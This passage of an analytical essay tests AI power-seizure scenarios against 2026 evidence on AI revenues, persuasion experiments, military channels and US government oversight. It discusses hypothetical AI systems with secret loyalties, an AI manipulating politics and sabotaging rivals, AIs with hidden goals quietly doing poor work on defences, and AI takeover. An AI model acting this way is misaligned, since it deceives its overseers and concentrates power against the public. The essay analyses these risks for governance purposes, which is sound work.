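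As with Agent-2, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution, because of its cost or to stay ahead. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the security argument. The leaked drafts also contained a commercial reason. In them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and promised to make it more efficient before any general release.

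Anthropic's later actions fit its stated reason fairly well. It had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. In June, Anthropic (2026) said it was releasing a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities. In October the company opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. This doesn't rule out that it also used the withheld model to speed up its own research in the meantime.

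Anthropic's lead may have ended before the restrictions did. By early May, about ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities. If so, even complete secrecy would have gained Anthropic only a couple of months. The leaked draft had described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in hacking, but Anthropic could compare it only with models it knew about. OpenAI may have been further along in March than anyone at Anthropic realised.

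### Secrets nobody has found

Outsiders can measure how long a secret lasted only after it ends, which makes secrets look shorter than they are. Suppose companies hide ten systems in January 2026. Four become public after two months, and the other six stay hidden for three years. In October 2026, an observer would know of only the four secrets that lasted two months, while the average for all ten would be more than 22 months.

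A longer record would correct part of this error, since some of the hidden systems would eventually become known. The Manhattan Project became a famous case of secrecy because it produced a bomb. A project that failed, or an AI that its owner used quietly and then replaced, might never enter the record.

Regular inspections would give a better estimate. If auditors recorded the abilities of every internal model each quarter, whether or not the company planned to sell it, they could later work out how long each one had stayed hidden. They could check the company's security logs for incidents in the same way. Checking a model's intentions would be much harder, because a secretly loyal AI that has not yet acted for its master may give the same answers as an honest one.

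## Whether superior AI becomes money, votes and force

A hidden lead gives a developer no power until the developer sells something, changes somebody's mind or defeats somebody. The scenarios pass over this step quickly. *AI 2027* covers OpenBrain's business in a few lines, the chief executive in Kastner's scenario becomes a national idol within a few paragraphs, and a robot industry appears in about a year. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence about whether superior AI makes money, some about whether it persuades people and very little about whether it helps defeat opponents by force.

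### Money

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for 2026. It assumes that AI companies' revenues tripled over 2025, a trend that online commenters pointed out rested on only about two years of data. FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of the scenario, worked out what OpenAI would need to reach the next stage, $100 billion of recurring revenue by mid-2027. Even if its consumer revenue grew from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion and its enterprise revenue from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion, about two thirds of the total would have to come from agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks for their users.

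Anthropic's accounts are now a good check on the $35 billion. On 26 October 2026 the company published the prospectus for its first public share sale, which disclosed its finances in full for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus, so these numbers are more trustworthy than an executive's remark in an interview.

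Most earlier figures for AI companies were *run rates*, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The table applies this calculation to Anthropic. The annual revenues come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and the second-quarter revenue from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The first-quarter revenue is the half-year total of $16.29 billion minus the second-quarter revenue.

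| Period | Revenue | Run rate at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | – |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46 billion |

At the end of June, a journalist could truthfully have reported that Anthropic had a run rate of $46 billion, although it had taken in only about $20 billion over the previous twelve months. A fast-growing company's run rate is a better guide to its revenue in the coming year than in the past one, and it is wrong for both if growth stops.

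In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter but expected it to pick up again. Even if revenue stayed at its second-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $39 billion in 2026, more than OpenBrain.

The figures for OpenAI are less certain. In November, SiliconANGLE (2025) put the industry's consensus estimate of the company's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company was making "well more" and suggested revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027. For 2026, Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that customers pay almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models together. If half of that goes to OpenAI, its annual run rate is a little under $60 billion.

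A run rate that a newspaper attributes to unnamed people is even weaker evidence, because readers can't tell which month it covers or what the company counts as revenue. Anthropic left its run rate blank in the prospectus, as Kahawatungu notes. Valuations have the same problem. Unnamed investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

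The scenario's revenue forecast has therefore held up well, and may have been too low. But in the real market, two developers may each have earned what the scenario forecast for one.

The revenue also comes from models that anyone can buy. It shows that people will pay a great deal for AI, but not that a developer can get rich from AI it keeps to itself, as Tegmark's Omega Team does. A company that sells a model gives up part of its lead for money, which it can then spend on building the next lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to do this. He describes its core business plan as AI that improves AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

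### What the money buys

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier, these costs were twice its revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value with the company. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

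A profit of that size could pay for a lot of lobbying, but it could not build a robot industry. Investors are a much larger source of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Investors provide this money because of what they expect AI to do later, so a developer can turn a lead into resources before earning anything from it.

Outside investors don't get control of the company in return for their money. Kahawatungu reports that seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Outside money could therefore strengthen a small group of insiders, the kind of concentration of power that is a danger in the coup scenarios.

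Other commitments limit what the insiders can do with the money. The Indian Express cites a New York Times count of Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and computing power, which are worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, though some are conditional. Anthropic must keep earning to meet these bills. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and any of them could spend less if they came to distrust the company. A developer in this position is rich but still depends on many people, a dependence that the plotters in the scenarios are trying to end.

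### The slow-adoption argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new capability takes a long time to make much difference, because developers have to turn it into products and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals. On this view, if a developer had a two-year lead in its laboratory, its customers might need much longer than two years to make use of it.

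Anthropic's sales look like evidence against this. For every $100 its customers spent a year ago, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who left. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950, and they include over half of the Fortune 500.

But sales measure how much AI people use, while Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about what people achieve with it. Financial Express notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges based on use. Suppose a software firm has AI write three times as much code but has no more reviewers or buyers than before. Its bill from Anthropic might triple while it finishes only a fifth more products. Anthropic would earn the same revenue from the firm if it had also tripled its finished products.

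Both sides could be right, because companies can start paying for AI within months and take years to reorganise around it. Epoch AI expects that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because people are still learning to use the ones they have. That supports the claim that adoption lags behind capability, though developers are earning tens of billions of dollars despite the lag.

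Slow adoption is a bigger obstacle to the later stages of the scenarios. Spending on Claude and GPT models is about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years, though Epoch AI warns that this is not a reasonable forecast. To rival governments through trade alone, a developer would need most of that thousandfold growth. That growth would have to come from industries such as construction, farming and health care, where software cannot do most of the work by itself and customers cannot switch quickly.

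### Votes

Using AI to gain political power depends on whether AI can change people's minds better than people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the participant to a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, without saying which. The chat typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved them.

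| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of humans | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
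| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement after two four-hour sessions was too small to rule out chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

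The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

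The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

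### From a conversation to an election

An experiment like this provides little evidence about who would win an election. Participants did not choose a candidate. They had volunteered for paid studies and spent 15 minutes reading arguments they might have closed in seconds at home. Feelings about a party or a politician may also be harder to change than an opinion on one policy.

A campaign would also have to reach enough people. Suppose it got a tenth of all voters to have such a conversation, and 2% of them still voted differently months later. That would move 0.2% of the electorate. If all of those voters switched from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.4 percentage points, which could decide a very close election. The example generously assumes that a change of 1.9 points on an opinion scale turns 2% of people into new supporters.

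A rival campaign with a similar AI could cancel much of the effect. All the AI models in the experiments came from well-known series such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so the results compare AI with people and don't measure how much a developer would gain from a secret model better than everyone else's. If most of the advantage comes from writing more facts faster, public models may already provide much of it, and greater intelligence might add less than it does in the scenarios.

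The experiments may also understate what AI could do, because people in the scenarios use it for hours every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or make it grow. They also warn that even if every campaign has the same AI, the company that supplies it could decide which positions it will argue for, and so gain influence that the campaigns would lose.

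### Whether anyone would notice

In Kastner's story, the chief executive secretly uses this supplier's advantage through many small favours from Agent-5 and slight sabotage of his rivals at important moments.

A reader who commented on the story doubted that such small actions could produce such a large result. The reader argued that many powerful people badly want to keep or gain power, so changing who wins would take a hard push. The reader guessed that subtle manipulation could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold, for example from about one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Similarly, the reader did not believe that TikTok could have put a candidate friendly to China's government into power in the United States, even if it had wanted to.

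The reader also thought that people who lose power on a large scale would notice something was wrong. Agent-5 could try to discredit them, but that would be fairly obvious manipulation followed by a huge cover-up, rather than a plot so subtle that investigators would find nothing even if they read every record.

Kastner replied that Agent-5 is active all over the internet at once and can adapt its influence to each person, whereas TikTok's owner had one app. Kastner added that the chief executive is already rich and admired, and with luck and political skill might have risen some of the way on his own. Kastner also thought an AI no better at politics than the best humans would have a good chance if it knew what everyone important wanted and could coordinate its dealings with all of them. Another commenter compared this to an army of a million robots, each of which only needs to be a competent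 soldier.

Someone else asked for the missing explanation of how an AI could make a man ruler of a country. Experiments and advertising show that messages can shift the average opinion of large groups, but the AI would have to get particular people to do particular things, such as appoint an adviser or drop an investigation. Kastner suggests one way this could work, based on Gerald Ford, who became President in 1974 without winning a national election. A scandal, real or invented, forces the Vice President to resign. The President, advised by Agent-5, nominates the chief executive as the replacement and then loses office too. This plan needs very few people to make the wrong decision, but journalists and rivals watch those people most closely.

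The sceptical reader partly changed their mind after learning how good Agent-5 is meant to be. *AI 2027* rates it far beyond the best human politicians by December 2027. The reader agreed that manipulation by such an AI would probably succeed, but still held the objection for a weaker AI.

So the two sides mostly disagree about how politically skilled the AI is, and no experiment has tested anything close to Agent-5. Hackenburg and colleagues' results slightly favour the sceptic, since an AI that argued its case openly for 15 minutes had only a small effect months later. Kastner's side can answer that the losers may notice the plot and still fail to stop it, as the rival chief executives do in his story. To stop it, somebody has to notice it, prove it and persuade others to act while they still can.

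### Force

Turning superior AI into military force involves the most steps that AI cannot complete alone. An army has to buy the AI, build it into weapons and trust it enough to use it. In *AI 2027*, purchasing rules and bureaucracy slow the Pentagon's first contract with OpenBrain. By 2028, fear of China has persuaded American commanders to take people out of military decisions. The scenario explains why commanders might want to hurry, but gives much less detail on how they replace or rewire equipment that took decades to buy.

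Hacking avoids some of these delays because it needs no factory and no new weapons. AI systems are already useful for both attacking and protecting computers. But an attacker who shuts down an opponent's networks still has to act before the opponent repairs them, and holding buildings and territory afterwards requires, in the scenarios, soldiers who obey or robots that replace them.

By the end of 2028, factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in about a year. At that rate they would produce about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, when the AI in the race ending kills humanity. If the doubling took five years instead, they would still produce about 20 million. The plot therefore depends more on factories reaching a million robots a month than on the one-year doubling time.

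If the factories made 10,000 robots a month at the end of 2028, they would have built only about 320,000 by mid-2030, even if output doubled every year. Reaching the higher figure would depend on how quickly managers could convert existing factories and whether suppliers could provide enough motors, batteries, sensors and metal at the same time. A superintelligent manager would waste less time and make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive and mines to open, and one missing part can stop an assembly line. No country has built anything like this, so the estimate is based on wartime conversions of industry and a guess about how much faster AI could manage them.

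The longer factories take to build, the more time others have to notice and respond. A government could inspect them, a rival could build its own, and workers could refuse to install the machines that will replace them. A lead of years in software may therefore give a developer only a few months' lead in usable force.

### Defenders with advanced AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the last stage of the scenario in a July 2025 essay. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point. Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI gains almost godlike power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though technology in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

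He argues that the same progress would help defenders. Better ventilation and faster detection could make an engineered disease much less likely to kill everyone. Software developers with good AI could find most serious flaws in their programs before release, which would take away the attacker's advantage. Someone targeted by a very persuasive AI could have a slightly weaker AI of their own to point out the tricks.

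These defences don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already has great influence would risk losing it in a failed attack, so a good chance of even partial failure might deter it. But Buterin accepts that the defences work only if local authorities run their own security without relying on the leading AI, the AI can't hack all of them at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

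Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody is left to build the defences. By 2028 the leading companies have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. Almost every new technology comes from AI systems that share the same hidden goals. Those systems can quietly do poor work on any defence that would stop them, and people might not notice, since the AI could make a show of funding projects that don't threaten its plans.

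He also thinks a well-meaning developer six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other during the intelligence explosion and at least one had trustworthy AI. He doubts this would happen, because he expects making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

Kokotajlo adds that secure computers would not be enough for a country that had to fight. Even if France protected its power grid from every hacker, it would still have to face a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

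Davidson, who led the report on AI-enabled coups, joined the discussion and was less pessimistic about the six-month gap. He argued that a defender half a year behind has time to catch up if robots and factories take years to spread. Kokotajlo's answer therefore depends on fast industrial growth, which is the weakest part of the scenario. Davidson also suggested that a company could check whether its AI was holding back by asking human experts for their own list of the fifty most promising defences. If the experts had a brilliant idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious. He thought it unlikely that a company would go to that much trouble. Kokotajlo replied that employees would struggle to tell a reasonable AI from a hostile one, and that those who became suspicious would not win over enough colleagues.

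Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on several points. Kokotajlo says that events would probably be messier than the clean victory in his story, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. He also agrees that hostility to openly available AI becomes riskier if defenders need such AI. Buterin claims only that people could choose to build the defences, not that they will. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same essay, doubted that people would build them in time. He noted that some people had already developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and that nobody had prepared an AI to talk them out of it.

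Buterin's objection is strongest where several developers have similar AI and physical change is slow, and much weaker once one developer has absorbed the others. In *AI 2027*, a lead in AI becomes military dominance largely because the government has already given OpenBrain its competitors' computing power and trusted it with the economy.

Money is the best-supported of the three channels. According to its accounts, a real company already earns more from AI than OpenBrain's $35 billion a year, though it does so by selling its models openly. Careful experiments support the first step in the political channel, that AI persuades better than people do, but the steps from there to control of a state are mostly conjecture. Force rests most on assumption, because no one has yet seen an AI developer turn better software into an army, and the scenarios require generals, factories and rival states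 all to give way within about three years.

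## When the government steps in, and whom that restrains

A national government could stop an AI developer at almost any point between building a better AI and gaining power from it. It can demand documents, cancel contracts, block exports and, if necessary, send armed agents. The scenarios differ on whether the government would act in time and whom its action would protect.

### The state's role in each scenario

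In the main version of Tegmark's story, the government never learns of the AI. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government directs AI development. In *AI 2027*, it shares control with the company, and in Kastner's story, it acts too late.

In the report on AI-enabled coups, the head of state may be the one planning to seize power. Taking an AI away from a developer's chief executive could then give it to someone who already commands an army.

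A government can step in through four kinds of intervention:

- *Information:* the developer tells officials, or lets inspectors see, what its AI can do and how it trains it.
- *Contract conditions:* the government sets terms as a customer and can stop buying.
- *Restrictions on release:* officials decide when, and to whom, a developer may offer a model.
- *Control of training:* officials can stop or direct the work that produces new models.

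| Story | Information | Contract conditions | Restrictions on release | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | Exposes the plan, unless the team lies | No effect, since the team needs no government contract | No effect, since Prometheus is never on sale | A raid ends the plan, as in Tegmark's other version |
| *Situational Awareness* | The executive has it, but Congress may not | Set the companies' duties and profits | Already part of the Project | Already in the government's hands |
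| *AI 2027* | Independent tests of Agent-4 might change a 6–4 vote | Improve security but leave the AI's goals alone | No effect on research inside OpenBrain | Separates the two endings |
| The chief executive's takeover | Training records might expose him, but reports on abilities would not | Could require outside checks before the Pentagon buys | Little effect, since Agent-5 passes its tests | Works only before the AI becomes loyal to him |
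| A coup by a head of state | Helps if courts and legislators get it too | A supplier's limits may obstruct him, and his own terms may help him | Can give him exclusive access | Lets him build loyal AI |

Restrictions on release would do the least to restrain research inside the company. Suppose a law requires a 30-day government test before any sale. A company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until October and then applies to sell it. Officials would first see the model nine months after it was finished, and they would never see it if the company didn't apply.

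Giving officials information would change more of the stories, but only if they ask for more than reports on what the AI can do. In Kastner's story, a record of who ordered each training run in August 2027 could lead investigators to the employees who gave the chief executive access.

Contract conditions work only while the company wants the government's business and the government can manage without the company's AI. Control of training is the most powerful tool, but officials need information to use it well. A President who plans to stay in office illegally would want that control most.

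### One national project or several

Merging the leading laboratories into one national project would give the government all four tools at once. The best argument for a merger is that it would allow more time to investigate warning signs. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of China. If it stops for three months to investigate, the competitor overtakes it. A project that combined both companies could stop for three months and still be five months ahead of China. It would also have fewer sites to guard, and Aschenbrenner thinks only a state can guard them well enough.

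The government might not need to nationalise any developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a centralized project that nobody else could train an advanced model. A literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but whether it would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

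The main objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. It removes the second supplier and the rival AI that the coup report relies on as checks, and it leaves an engineer who objects to an order with no competitor to work for. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposed centralising, mostly for this reason. They thought the other effects could go either way. A merger would end the race between American companies but might make China race harder, and a single project could have better security but would attract more determined spies.

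In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race that such a project would probably join. A country races because it believes superintelligence will let the winner dominate everyone else, but they argue that the same belief implies that winning is dangerous. If China shares the belief, it has a strong reason to attack before the United States wins. An AI powerful enough to defeat China would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and it could free the people in charge from democratic limits.

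Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other was holding back too. If so, governments would gain a lot from ways to verify an agreement. But the description fits only if both governments take the dangers seriously. A President who thinks his engineers can control the AI may still prefer to win.

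This argument is weaker against a government project meant to go slowly. Such a project might use its lead to test its AI and negotiate with China. But it would still put the best AI under one management, so Hadshar and Davidson's objection would remain. I find their objection the harder of the two to answer.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should merge the laboratories, but suggests ways to make a merged project less dangerous. One is a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of a new model or an expansion of an AI's permissions. Congress would grant that power, whereas the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* was created by a contract. Both junior staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue for them.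 The project would also plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

Technical teams would have to report to the leadership every few months, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A rule based on it would require more frequent reports as progress sped up, which matters in a fast takeoff. At OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a quarterly report would cover more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Under their own safety rules, OpenAI tests after each doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, they would run six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

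For urgent warnings, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, a system that sends critical intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning is useful only if the recipient wants to hear it. The board would also need AI good enough to check the project's AI.

### What Washington did in 2026

The US government did not merge the laboratories in 2026, but it intervened far more than it had the year before.

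| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February or March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Two procurement laws | Leverage |
| 2 June | Testing before release | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Knowledge of models close to release |
| 6 June | Power to drop uncooperative suppliers | Presidential memorandum | Leverage |
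| 12 June | Foreigners lose access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Control over who may use a model |
| 4 August | Rules for the June tests | Unpublished voluntary framework | Knowledge, and perhaps brief control of internal use |
| 29 September | White House Accord | None, since it is voluntary | A promise of audits |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | Advice on new rules |
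| 3 December | Deadlines under the Accord | None, since they are voluntary | Dates by which to judge the promise |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) dates the designation to February, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) dates it to March and explains that the government relied on two laws.

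Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Until it wins, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

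The majority held that FASCSA does not require the government to prove bad intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, update it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

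This case involves both dangers in the coup report. A company that trains an army's AI could train it to serve the company's chief executive, so the Pentagon has good reason to worry about what its suppliers put into a model. But a supplier that refuses to build AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons also removes one source of help for a President who wants to misuse the army. Anthropic stated its limits openly, so they are quite unlike a secret loyalty. Excluding Anthropic doesn't solve the Pentagon's problem, because any replacement will also train its own model, and the Pentagon would have to inspect that training to find a hidden loyalty.

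The designation gave the government leverage because it could penalize refusal, but it did not let the government change Claude. The government also needed the product. Axios reported in May that the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models. The memorandum of 6 June extended the leverage to other companies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) explains that the memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers who repeatedly act against its policy. The memorandum also bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, though the executive branch would enforce that ban on itself.

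### Testing and restricting models before release

In early May, the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. The executive order of 2 June went further by setting up a voluntary process across several agencies. The National Security Agency decides which models the process covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump feared that this would hold back innovation.

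Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted without relying on voluntary cooperation, using its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials about a gap in the models' safeguards. That warning seems to have been enough to prompt the order, whereas in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors ask the government to slow OpenBrain down and fail.

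The export order was the closest the government came to control in 2026, but it restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. If "any foreign national" included Anthropic's own foreign employees, the order would also have restricted some internal use.

The White House presented the rules for the June process to leading developers on 4 August but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rules cover closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined which abilities or risks qualify. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions.

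That timing would miss any months of internal use before launch. A review also does little to slow research if staff can keep using the model during it. Nolan mentions a reported rule that could change this by requiring companies to hold the model in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access. If the rule is strict, it gives the government a brief say over internal use, but only for models that developers choose to submit.

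President Biden's 2023 executive order required earlier notice than the 2026 process, which starts close to launch. Companies had to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not require any particular test, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name isn't evidence of how capable the models are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check those controls, works with an outside auditor, and appoints an independent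 committee of its board to receive the results.

The Accord is potentially broader than the June order because it includes a promise to monitor models during training. But it specifies no common auditor or testing method, and the auditors report to the board. A company could keep every promise without the government learning anything about its best internal model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves".

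The Accord may still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. On 3 December, the White House met the signatories and announced dates for the next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their board committees' first meetings by then.

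Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days to send the President its recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter includes considering whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Mandatory incident reports would show him what had already gone wrong, but would not reveal a powerful internal model that had caused no incident.

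One of the group's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, welcomed the ruling against Anthropic by saying that no private company would put its opinions into the chain of command. This principle is reasonable in a democracy whose chain of command obeys the law, but the coup report is about a case where the chain of command breaks the law.

### How the scenarios compare with the record

Aschenbrenner was right that security fears would draw in a government that had promised to leave AI alone. Trump cancelled Biden's AI rules at the start of his term, but within a year and a half he was setting up tests of new models. Companies still decide what to train, though, and nothing like the Project exists yet.

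*AI 2027* comes closer to the real government's methods. Its government also begins with contracts and private briefings and worries most about hacking, but its White House supports one leading company. In 2026 the real government punished a leading company, kept using its products, and then invited it to sign an accord with five others. No company had the government entirely on its side, which makes it harder for a company to turn a small technical lead into a political advantage.

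Congress may also have more influence than *AI 2027* gives it. In that scenario, Congress starts issuing subpoenas about Agent-4 in October 2027, after a leak. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate that November. The new committee chairs can start questioning executives about internal models in January 2027, before anything leaks, if they know what to ask.

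Kastner's story can't yet be checked against the record, because a chief executive who had secretly secured an AI's loyalty in 2026 could have taken part in every voluntary test and signed the Accord.

### Too much power and too little oversight

Critics who fear government overreach point to how broad the court's ruling is. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may turn a law about hostile suppliers into a tool against any domestic company whose limits conflict with the government's wishes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the unpublished review process amounts to a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer government-approved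 models, which would help the largest companies.

Others think the government is doing too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that rules to protect the public don't work if only technology companies can read them. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, with decisions that people can question. The Brennan Center doubts that the government has enough experts to do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff.

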